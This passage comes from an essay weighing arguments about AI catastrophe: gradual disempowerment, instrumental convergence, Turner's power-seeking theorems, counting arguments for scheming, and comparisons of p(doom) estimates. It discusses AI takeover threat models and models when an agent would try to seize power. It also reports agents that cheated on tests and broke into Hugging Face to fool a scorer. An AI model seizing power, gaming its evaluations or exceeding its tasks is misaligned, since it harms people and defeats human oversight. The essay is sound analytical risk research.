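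Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and his colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops in their account all make the problem worse. Jedlička thinks a realistic account must also include feedback that counteracts it, such as political movements, conflict and people's dislike of being pushed around.

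A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose people lose 5% of their influence to AI, and that each loss causes a further loss *r* times as large. If *r* is less than 1, the total loss is

5% / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, people lose 10% of their influence in all, which they could probably tolerate. If it is 0.9, they lose 50%. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit's mechanisms raise *r*, while Jedlička's lower it. Nobody has measured *r*, and it could change over time, since workers can strike effectively only while employers need them.

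Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it will fail even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organize well before it can. He calls such a sudden change a "social singularity". It could prevent gradual disempowerment, but it could also be violent, so accounting for resistance makes the outcome less certain but not necessarily safer. He also expects countries to respond differently, and those that restrict AI may then have to compete with others that don't.

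Barnett (2020) also expects society to respond strongly. In a 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, an ongoing series of short posts, he writes that he finds it difficult to name a single technology that society clearly regulates too little, and he sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different. Ryan Greenblatt replied with two counterexamples, synthetic biology and AI itself. Barnett's expectation is reassuring about gradual disempowerment, but he uses it to argue against pushing for more regulation now. If many people follow that advice, society's response may be weaker than he expects.

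### Living off capital

People might remain well off after losing their jobs if they own the companies and machines that replace them. For this reason, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* unconvincing as stated. It says that people will no longer earn wages, but by default some will still own assets that bring in a large income. It adds that only a small fraction of humanity will own such assets, so everyone else would depend on taxes, gifts or a wider distribution of property.

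Barnett made a similar point in the discussion under Kulveit's post. Retired people already live on savings, investments and government payments, and the law protects individuals from a society that could easily overpower them. He thinks the law could protect people from more powerful AIs in the same way. Another reader asked how that would work, since chimpanzees and dolphins could not have used a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats.

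Barnett's comparison works because each person in today's society benefits from rules that protect everyone. AIs might also want secure property and fear that taking it from humans would set a precedent for taking it from one another. But they would have less reason for that fear if they could easily distinguish the two cases. People have often kept firm property rights for themselves while denying them to others.

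The same reader asked whether AIs would invest better than people and eventually own nearly all the capital. Suppose people start with 90% of the world's capital and AIs with 10%, and people's capital grows by 5% a year while AIs' grows by 8%. People would own about 35% after 100 years and about 3% after 200, but their wealth would grow more than 130-fold in the first century. In this invented case, people's share collapses, as the reader suggested, even though they become much richer, as Barnett said they could.

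Whether that wealth is enough depends on what it can buy. If AIs make food, medicine and houses very cheap, a shrinking share of the economy could support everyone in comfort. But AIs might also bid up the price of land and energy, which people can't do without. Owners' investments would also have to keep up with the economy. According to a reply to the critics of Kulveit's paper, an index fund, which holds a small piece of many companies, might not easily track an economy changing so quickly.

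### Whether a peaceful handover is a catastrophe

Barnett may not regard gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe. In a comment on Kulveit's post, he suggested that it could be good from an impartial point of view, and even worth pushing for, if it happens peacefully. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. AIs could likewise become more powerful while people became richer through trade with them.

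Barnett's argument also depends on whether AIs matter morally. In *Quick takes*, he says that on various physicalist views, which explain the mind in physical terms, AIs should be conscious even if their preferences differ from ours. He is happy to give them some control over the future, as he would with human children who don't share all his values. If AIs feel nothing, this part of his argument is much weaker, because their civilization might contain nobody who could enjoy it. However, Barnett notes that some theories give weight to preferences even if the being that has them isn't conscious.

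He does care about people now alive. He says he wouldn't accept an increase of about 40 percentage points in the risk of human extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing. A violent takeover would therefore still be a disaster by his standards, and a handover that left most people destitute probably would be too.

But it can be hard to tell a peaceful handover from a violent one. In another exchange, Barnett argued that an AI able to conquer the world might prefer to trade, because even small losses from a war could outweigh the gains. He conceded that this didn't address a future in which people hand over control lawfully. His critic imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalize the heat from their factories, which eventually boils the oceans. Barnett said he would call this both violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the AIs. The critic then replaced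 the bribes with legal lobbying. In that version the AIs would kill people without breaking any law, though few of those people would have agreed to it.

A reader of *Quick takes* worried that the change would be irreversible and wanted to spend more time learning about AI before making it. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. Another reader thought caution might have been right in that case too, if people could have used the time to learn something, since nobody knew in advance that industrialisation would turn out well.

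These questions of value can change a p(doom) as much as a forecast can. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that people gradually and permanently lose most of their influence to AIs. She thinks they will end up destitute or dead in a quarter of those cases and live comfortably in the rest. If she counts any permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, this route adds a risk of 20%. If she counts only destitution and death, it adds 5%. Combining each figure with a 1% risk from misaligned AI, and treating the two routes as independent, gives

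1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8%

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 6.0%

Her forecast is the same in both calculations. Barnett has put his chance of doom this century, assuming no global pause, at under 20%, far below Duvenaud's 70–80%. Some of that gap may come from different views about which futures are bad, but the two men probably also disagree about how well people would live once nobody needed their work.

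## Whether the remaining worries depend on the rejected reasoning about goals

The freight company's AI can help push people aside without having goals of its own. Turner's worry about trained agents is different, because it concerns what an AI will pursue and how far it will go. A critic could call this worry inconsistent with the rest of his position. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner doubts the claim that training favours systems that optimize for goals because such systems score well. He doubts that this provides more than one bit of evidence for dangerous goals, which would double the odds of them. Yet he also says that developers who train for agency may well get it, and that it may be broad in scope. Both arguments involve inferring an AI's goals from how its developers trained it. If that inference is too weak to support the pessimists' fear, it's hard to see why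 it should support Turner's.

Belrose and Pope face a milder version of the charge. They deny that a network has a separate component that stores its goal and that training could give almost any content, but they accept that some AIs will behave as if they had goals. On their view, a worry about goal-directed agents is a worry about patterns of behaviour, and they would still have to say which patterns training is likely to produce.

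### Thermostats, people and maximizers

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022), an essay for the research project AI Impacts, breaks the usual argument for AI catastrophe into three claims: superhuman AIs will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and AIs with such goals will probably take control of the future. Grace suspects that the reasons for expecting AIs to have goals support only a weak kind of goal-directedness, while the claim that those goals are deadly requires a much stronger kind.

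The strong kind is utility maximization, which means always choosing the option whose outcome one expects to score highest on a fixed scale. A maximizer has a reason to control anything that helps it influence the result. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they will probably fight over the energy.

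No physical system can maximize perfectly, because the calculations are too hard. Grace therefore calls every real goal-seeker a "pseudo-agent" and places them roughly along a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end. A system near the other end might keep your room at 68 degrees by rebuilding your house, buying research and founding a mining empire. People are somewhere in between, and she thinks they are already similar enough to maximizers to be alarming.

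A system could be very useful while being less of a maximizer than a person is. Grace describes one that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It would never look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. She thinks something similar could be true of a much cleverer AI that runs Walmart's strategy. It might forecast the market and plan against competitors, yet never consider building nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because it has learned to behave like someone running a shop.

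Some people expect such systems to turn into maximizers anyway, since an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to fix them. Grace gives an example where the fix fails. An agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. She suspects that most fixes go better, but nobody knows how fast they would make an AI more consistent, or how consistent it must be before it is dangerous.

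### What customers pay for

Customers want to state an objective and have the AI work out how to achieve it. That gives developers a reason to build agents, but Grace argues that it doesn't give them a reason to make those agents as close to maximizers as possible. If maximizers do terrible damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, less extreme versions will do less damage, but enough for customers to notice. Employers likewise often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in ways they can't foresee.

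Suppose a cautious agent earns its owner $10 million a year. A pushier one earns $12 million but does $5 million of damage, of which the owner bears $1 million. The owner chooses the pushier agent because she keeps $11 million, although society as a whole would be better off with the cautious one. An even pushier agent earns $13 million but costs her $4 million in damage, so she turns it down. She ends up choosing more agency than is good for society but less than the maximum, which is the outcome Grace expects from the market.

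Her argument works only for damage that shows up early enough for customers to respond. If an agent behaves well for five years and then does something irreversible, customers won't have had a reason to avoid it. Competition also can't correct the mistake afterward if the market has been destroyed.

In 2022, Grace guessed that the training methods of the time produced systems closer to a bundle of reflexes than to a maximizer, though she added that those systems weren't the concern. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for ways to reach their goal far more widely than the house-tidier would. But that goal seems mostly to have been passing a test, and Grace points out that a short-term goal gives little reason to take over the world. For example, someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't use that time to raise money for better chess lessons.

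The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on an agent that searches widely for means and cares about results far enough ahead for lasting power to be useful. Customers are clearly paying for AI that searches widely. Grace expects less demand for very distant goals, because people often plan years ahead but rarely a century. But goals that look a few years ahead may be enough if an AI can gain a lot of power in that time.

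### The four routes compared

The table sets out what each route to catastrophe assumes about goals.

| Route | Whose goals do the harm | Where those goals come from | Must the AI want power for itself? | Does the case need a count of possible goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by results | The AI's | Rewards in training and the instructions people give it | Yes, at least as a means to its task | Disputed |
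| Misuse | The user's | Human motives such as hatred, greed or hostility between states | No | No |
| Concentration of power | A ruler's or an owner's | Ambition, or fear of what rivals will do | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Those of companies and governments | Competition for profit, revenue and military strength | No | No |

An AI may seek power in a misuse catastrophe too, as in Biderman's example, but only because its builder chose that aim. An AI used in a coup only has to follow orders. Turner can therefore worry about misuse by states and about centralized power without relying on the reasoning he rejects.

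The freight company example of gradual disempowerment assumes only that firms close if they lose money for long enough. This is a form of selection, so the worry may seem closer to the rejected reasoning than the others do, but it doesn't assume that training resembles evolution.

Grace rewrites the argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they are far more capable than any one person, yet few people think they will wipe us out. She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and says that anyone who relies on this difference should make it part of the argument. Kulveit and his colleagues include it in theirs, which concerns what happens when institutions stop needing people.

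The routes can also combine. If a president seizes power with an army of AIs that are secretly disloyal, the risk also depends on the AIs' own goals. That part of the risk belongs in the table's first row, along with Turner's worry about agents that people assign to large projects.

### From agency to power

Turner has a good answer to part of the charge. The argument for scheming that he rejects concerns models not trained to pursue goals, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning directly rewards a model for getting results. Turner can predict that such a model will get better at pursuing results without using a counting argument.

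But an agent can pursue results without taking over the world. People usually connect the two by appealing to instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps with most goals, so agents with very different goals will all tend to seek it. *Instrumental Convergence?* illustrates the idea with an agent called Sia, who is more likely to achieve her ends, whatever they are, if she stays alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro concluded that even if we know nothing about such an agent's final goals, we should expect it to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources.

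Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines how much this thesis has to carry. He starts from an argument that Carlsmith first published in 2021, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
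4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Turner's worries already assume something like the claims about possibility and incentives. The dispute is mainly about whether alignment is hard and whether misaligned agents would seek power. According to Thorstad, people defend both claims with instrumental convergence. They argue that power is useful for many different goals, so it is hard to find a useful goal for which an agent wouldn't want power.

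Thorstad thinks this defence conflates claims of very different strength. Power may raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, because it may care about other things too. Even if it pursues some power, it may stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that want power so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it.

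A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose achieving its goal is worth 1 to an agent and failing is worth 0. If it keeps to permitted means, it succeeds with probability *p*. An attempt to seize power works with probability *q*, after which the agent is certain to achieve its goal. If the attempt fails, people shut the agent down and it achieves nothing. Let *h* be how much the agent minds making the attempt, on the same scale. It will try to seize power only if

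*q* − *h* > *p*

Grace's doubts mostly concern *q*. For example, she would like a good romance, and controlling the universe might help, but trying to take it over would be a very bad way to find a partner. Similarly, an AI with a 90% chance of finishing its task honestly and a 1% chance of seizing power has no reason to rebel, even if it doesn't care about people at all.

The answer changes if the agent has almost no chance of succeeding honestly. With *p* at 0.1% and *q* still at 1%, the agent will make the attempt unless *h* is at least 0.009. This fits what happened before the attack on Hugging Face, when agents stuck with impossible tasks usually led the search for a way to cheat. The answer also changes as AIs become more powerful. If *q* rises to 95% while *p* stays at 90%, the agent will make the attempt unless *h* is at least 0.05. More capable AIs will also get better at honest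 work, which raises *p*, but people will probably give them harder tasks.

We can apply this model to a particular agent without knowing whether power would help with most possible goals. If its task is to raise a company's profits over five years, we only need to know whether power would help with that. Turner's worry therefore depends on a limited form of instrumental convergence, which covers only the goals that developers train for or users assign. Most of the uncertainty is then about *h*, the agent's reluctance to do harm, which depends on how its training generalizes.

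### How much an agent minds

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this reluctance. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He argues that a system that understands instructions this well doesn't need people to spell out every exception in advance.

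Thorstad has a similar reply to experiments in which AIs learn the wrong goal. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He accepts that AIs may be somewhat misaligned, but thinks a small error, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, would not lead an AI to disempower humanity. He knows of no experiment that shows anything close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require.

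GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model knew what to say about a proposal put to it in plain words. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew they were going beyond their tasks, and they went ahead. Thorstad could fairly reply that breaking into a company to fool a scorer is far less serious than harming all of humanity. The attack suggests that agents can set aside their reluctance when they get stuck, but it doesn't show how much harm they would accept.

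Values can also survive training better than Russell's example implies. One commenter on Turner's memo pointed out that an agent may learn to judge plans by complicated standards, such as helpfulness and rule-following, that a programmer would struggle to write into a reward function. The commenter warned that this makes the agent's motives harder to predict. For instance, a reward that covers only the short term can still produce an agent that cares about the long term.

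### What Turner's theorems prove

Turner once tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing, and he now says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. In the 2021 version that Thorstad discusses, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It multiplies rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. The power of a state *x* is

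Power(*x*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*x*) − R(*x*)]

Here R(*x*) is the reward for being in *x* now, and V*(*x*) is the total reward the agent can collect from now on if it acts perfectly. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states or move between them goes to the better one and stays there. The better of two such rewards averages 2/3, so that is its power. With 99 connected states, its power would be 0.99, so power in this sense increases with the agent's options.

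According to the theorems, states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, and moving towards them tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states. Suppose the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, and the agent must choose between shutting down and entering the two-state room. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so an agent that is patient enough should enter the room in the other four. If the room had 99 states and all the rewards differed, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one assignment in a hundred.

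*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the tendency to seek power also appears in many imperfect ways of making decisions. The decision-maker only has to be retargetable, meaning roughly that a change to its goal would redirect its choices. This largely answers the objection that trained agents don't act perfectly.

In his 2024 memo, Turner nevertheless jokes that he is "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites these two papers as examples. One commenter was puzzled because power-seeking seemed to come from optimization pressure, not from a count. The theorems involve both, since they assume that the agent's goal guides its choices, then count shuffled goals to show that most favour keeping options open. They don't describe which goals training produces. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*,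 Turner separates the probability that seeking power is the best policy from the probability that an AI learns to seek it. His theorems mostly address the first, while his worry about trained agents concerns the second.

Thorstad illustrates the gap with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of ways to shuffle the values that favour a crime from 1 in 2 to 18 in 24, but it makes him no more likely to commit one.

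He also shows that the result is easy to reverse. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a clever agent will see that all these states are much the same. In the second case, we can't infer much about what the agent will choose from the number of states.

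Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not want to disempower anyone. Turner and his colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents would go on to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Turner rejects his own theorems as well as the counting argument for scheming. This helps his defence, because the critic can't accuse him of keeping a counting argument because it suited him.

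### Counting plans instead of goals

Some pessimists think the danger doesn't depend on an AI's goals. In 2023, Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine a plan picked at random from all the plans that would achieve some very ambitious technological result, such as a fast-running computer copy of a human brain, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. He thought carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the task itself is dangerous because most ways to do it involve gaining a lot of power.

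Turner replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that treating the plan as randomly chosen also assumes something about the AI. An AI that hates lying will settle on a different plan from one that hates people. Reality determines how much harder it is to succeed safely, which he calls the alignment tax, but the AI's way of choosing plans determines whether it chooses a safe plan despite that difficulty. He allows that someone could make a weaker conjecture, that optimizing an AI hard for success may by default produce one that chooses dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

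Turner calls this a valid conjecture and doesn't say he believes it, but it is very close to what he would need to argue that trained agents will probably seek power. It also involves counting, though of plans rather than goals. A commenter defended such counts with the example of two containers of gas connected by a sliding door. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side, which is a good explanation of why closing the door won't trap that many there, even though a sufficiently clever device could.

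The gas example works because someone closing a door in the ordinary way doesn't sort the particles. Whether the same is true of training depends on the kind of training. Outcome-based reward is similar in that it gives the same score to every plan that passes, whatever its method. However, pretraining has already made the model much more likely to produce some of those plans than others.

Suppose 100 plans would complete a task and 90 of them are dangerous. A random choice would be dangerous 90% of the time. If the model is 50 times as likely to try any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, the share falls to

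90 / (90 + 10 × 50) = 15%

On a harder task with only one safe plan left, it rises to

90 / (90 + 1 × 50) = 64%

These numbers are made up, but they show when a count can matter. The model's preference for safe plans is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only that preference would miss the added danger when a harder task leaves fewer safe plans. Further training would then reinforce whichever plans worked, including the dangerous ones. Using the count alone would still overestimate the danger in both cases, because it ignores the model's preference.

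### How far the charge succeeds

The critic's best point is about the scope of an agent's aims. Developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, not for wanting influence that outlasts them. If Turner fears that the agent will have broad aims, he must think that training could produce one even though many other aims would have earned the same reward. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument relies on the same ignorance about what training favours. If that ignorance justifies some concern about trained agents, it should also justify some concern about pretrained models.

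Turner can accept much of this. He says only that broad agency might result, and he already wants developers to test pretrained models for scheming. He also has a reason to worry more about trained agents, and it doesn't rely on ignorance. Rewarding agents for results strengthens particular habits, and experiments such as the one by MacDiarmid and colleagues can measure how far those habits spread. Nobody could have predicted the results of that experiment by counting possible goals.

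The charge therefore fails against Turner's claim that such training is dangerous, but it would succeed if he claimed that trained agents will probably try to take over. He would then need to know how long their aims last and how much they mind doing harm, and he can't establish either from his theorems or the present evidence. Anyone who rejects instrumental convergence and concludes that trained agents are safe needs to know the same things. A single widely used agent with a long-term goal and too little restraint could be dangerous even if most possible goals were harmless.

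Some pessimists never relied on the counting argument. One commenter on Turner's memo said the argument had contributed basically nothing to their belief that alignment is hard, to which they gave a probability between 10% and 99%. They said a vague intuition that scheming would help with a large class of goals had contributed a great deal. Belrose and Pope's refutation hardly affects this person's view, but Thorstad's objections do, because the intuition is a form of instrumental convergence.

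Grace ends up in a similar place to Turner. She finds gaps throughout the basic argument but thinks enough of them could close in the wrong direction to make existential risk a reasonable concern. She doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Her approach suggests how a reader could estimate the risk from trained agents without counting goals. Suppose the reader gives an 80% chance that such agents will search widely for new means, a 30% chance that they will then have long-term aims, a 20% chance that they will have too little restraint, and a 50% chance that nobody will stop them. Her estimate is

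0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.4%

If she also believed that nearly any long-term aim would overwhelm an agent's restraint, she might raise the 20% to 70%, which would bring her estimate to 8.4%. In this invented case, strong instrumental convergence accounts for 6 of the 8.4 percentage points, and her estimate would still be 2.4% if she gave it up.

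## How the estimates compare with the pessimists'

Published lists of p(doom) estimates put Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, almost a hundred times Belrose and Pope's 1%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a list ranging from 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. It also warns that people define doom differently, so a fair comparison has to start with what each person was estimating.

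Yudkowsky's figure has no deadline. He and Nate Soares claim in their book that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They can believe this and still think extinction is less likely overall. For example, if Yudkowsky gave a 40% chance that governments would permanently ban such systems, his overall figure would be 0.6 × 95%, or 57%.

### Where the high numbers come from

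Evan Hubinger, who defended the argument from counting parameter settings against Belrose and Pope, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). According to GDN Online, he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about AI that improves itself. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) both give his date as 2030, but he meant about 2036. The mistake more than doubles the risk per year.

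Sam Marks, who also works at Anthropic, publicly supported the warning. He gave no number but wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Marks had earlier called evolution a misleading analogy for many aspects of alignment, so people can doubt that argument without concluding that the risk is low.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

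Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, gives a higher figure for a different event. In three lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing goals of some kind decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thinks many people might well die, but his definition doesn't require it.

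Christiano now seems much more worried about an AI takeover than he was in 2023, when he put the probability at 22%. His newer estimate is about 50%, though unlike the 22%, it assumes hasty development. Many lists still give his 46% from 2023, which makes the change look small, but that figure covered every way in which humanity might irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

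Joe Carlsmith's 25% for scheming isn't a p(doom) either. He estimated the risk of catastrophe in 2021 by giving a probability to each of the six claims in his argument about power-seeking AI, assuming each time that the earlier claims were true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, and later raised it to over 10%. The first two factors in his original estimate are the chance that people can build powerful agents by then and the chance that they have strong incentives to do so, which multiply to 52%. If we assume both conditions hold, the risk is 9.9%. Nearly all of the gap between his original 5% and a 10% estimate therefore came from doubt that people would have the ability and incentives to build such AI by 2070, not from a disagreement about alignment.

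Ryan Greenblatt's figure of about 15% for misaligned AIs of exactly human ability doesn't include the risk from smarter systems that come later.

Some recent estimates come from interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the chance to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented among them.

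AI Impacts surveyed a much broader sample of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median was 5% a year earlier. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

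Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. An estimate of 1% is therefore fairly ordinary among AI researchers, and the question covered every way AI could cause the outcome, including misuse.

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Time limit | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, undated | Over 95% | "Doom"; in his book, the death of everyone | None given | In his book, that somebody builds superintelligence by current methods | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
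| Soares, 2025 | No separate number | The death of everyone | None given | The same | His book with Yudkowsky |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | None for this figure | The fastest, easiest development | Christiano and Wiblin |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | None given | SMARTmania |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | None given | Axios |
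| Hinton, various | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | None given | Axios |
| Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | None given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | About 15% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | None given | AIs of exactly human ability, default path | His comment on Byrnes's post |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | His report on power-seeking AI |
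| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | None | Portfolio |

### Converting the deadlines

Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while many forecasts run to 2100, which is 7.4 decades away. If every decade carried the same 10% risk, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 = 54%

Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate has no deadline, so it has to cover at least this century. Comparing the two estimates over the same period widens the gap from 10% against 1% to 54% against 1%.

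A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for car accidents, which are about as likely next year as this year. It fits AI badly if most of the danger comes when people first build something they can't control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives in the next decade and a 95% chance that it arrives by 2100, and that its arrival leads to extinction in one case out of five. The risk is then

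0.50 × 0.20 = 10%

for the next decade and

0.95 × 0.20 = 19%

for the whole period to 2100. If people survive the arrival, they don't face the same danger again every ten years. Hubinger could therefore hold his 10% and give anything from a little over 10% to more than 54% for the century, and he hasn't published a figure that would settle it.

Forecasters do seem to expect an uneven risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert gives 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That works out at about 2% a decade between 2030 and 2050, but only 1.1% a decade afterwards. (These are medians across many people, so the rates are rough.)

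People also disagree widely about timing. Online, two people compared their forecasts of the risk of dying in a global catastrophe. One expected 40% of the risk up to 2040 to fall before mid-2028, because much of it lies in futures where AI moves too fast for anyone to build defences. The other expected only 1% of it to fall by then. A contributor to the discussion of *the basic argument for ai safety* thinks superintelligence is much more likely in decades that follow surprising progress, but would suspect it is impossible if it hadn't arrived within a century of such progress.

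### What the definitions explain

Estimates of AI risk depend on which event is being forecast. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than five times the 0.38% chance they gave that it would cause extinction by then, according to figures in The Irish Times.

Adjustments of this size can be tried on Christiano's coin flip. Assume that half of AI takeovers would end in extinction, and that realistic policies halve the chance of a takeover compared with building AI as fast as possible. Both fractions are guesses. His 50% then becomes

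0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

for extinction. The gap with Belrose and Pope falls from fiftyfold to about twelvefold, which is a large reduction but leaves most people on one side or the other of an important line.

Misuse also needs adding back, because Belrose and Pope left it out. One published estimate gives 6% to all the existential catastrophes AI might contribute to without a loss of control, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear wars. Combined with the 1%, it gives

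1 − 0.99 × 0.94 = 6.9%

which is not far below Hinton's range. But the same 6% belongs in any pessimist's total too, if the pessimist left it out. Greenblatt's 15% is for misalignment only, and with the addition it becomes

1 − 0.85 × 0.94 = 20.1%

Adding misuse reduces the ratio between the two estimates from 15 to about 3, but the difference only falls from 14 percentage points to 13, and the disagreement about misaligned AI remains unresolved. Adding misuse matters more when the pessimist's number already includes it, as Hinton's and Hubinger's may. It matters less for extinction than for existential catastrophe in general, because few misuse scenarios kill everyone.

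The 2023 exercise in which a group of sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 also included a group of people who were worried about AI, and they gave 20%. The estimates differed by a factor of about 170, even though the two groups had spent weeks discussing their reasons. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because both groups were estimating the same event by the same deadline. The organizers deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the result is little evidence of how common such gaps are.

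### The judgements behind the remaining gap

What remains is a disagreement about the chance that powerful AI will be misaligned and that nobody will be able to correct it. Three judgements seem to do most of the work, and people don't have to differ wildly on any of them to end up far apart. Suppose an optimist gives a 20% chance that methods of control stop working somewhere past human level. If they do, she gives a 20% chance that AI is improving too fast for people to notice in time, and then a 25% chance that nobody contains the damage. Her total is

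0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1%

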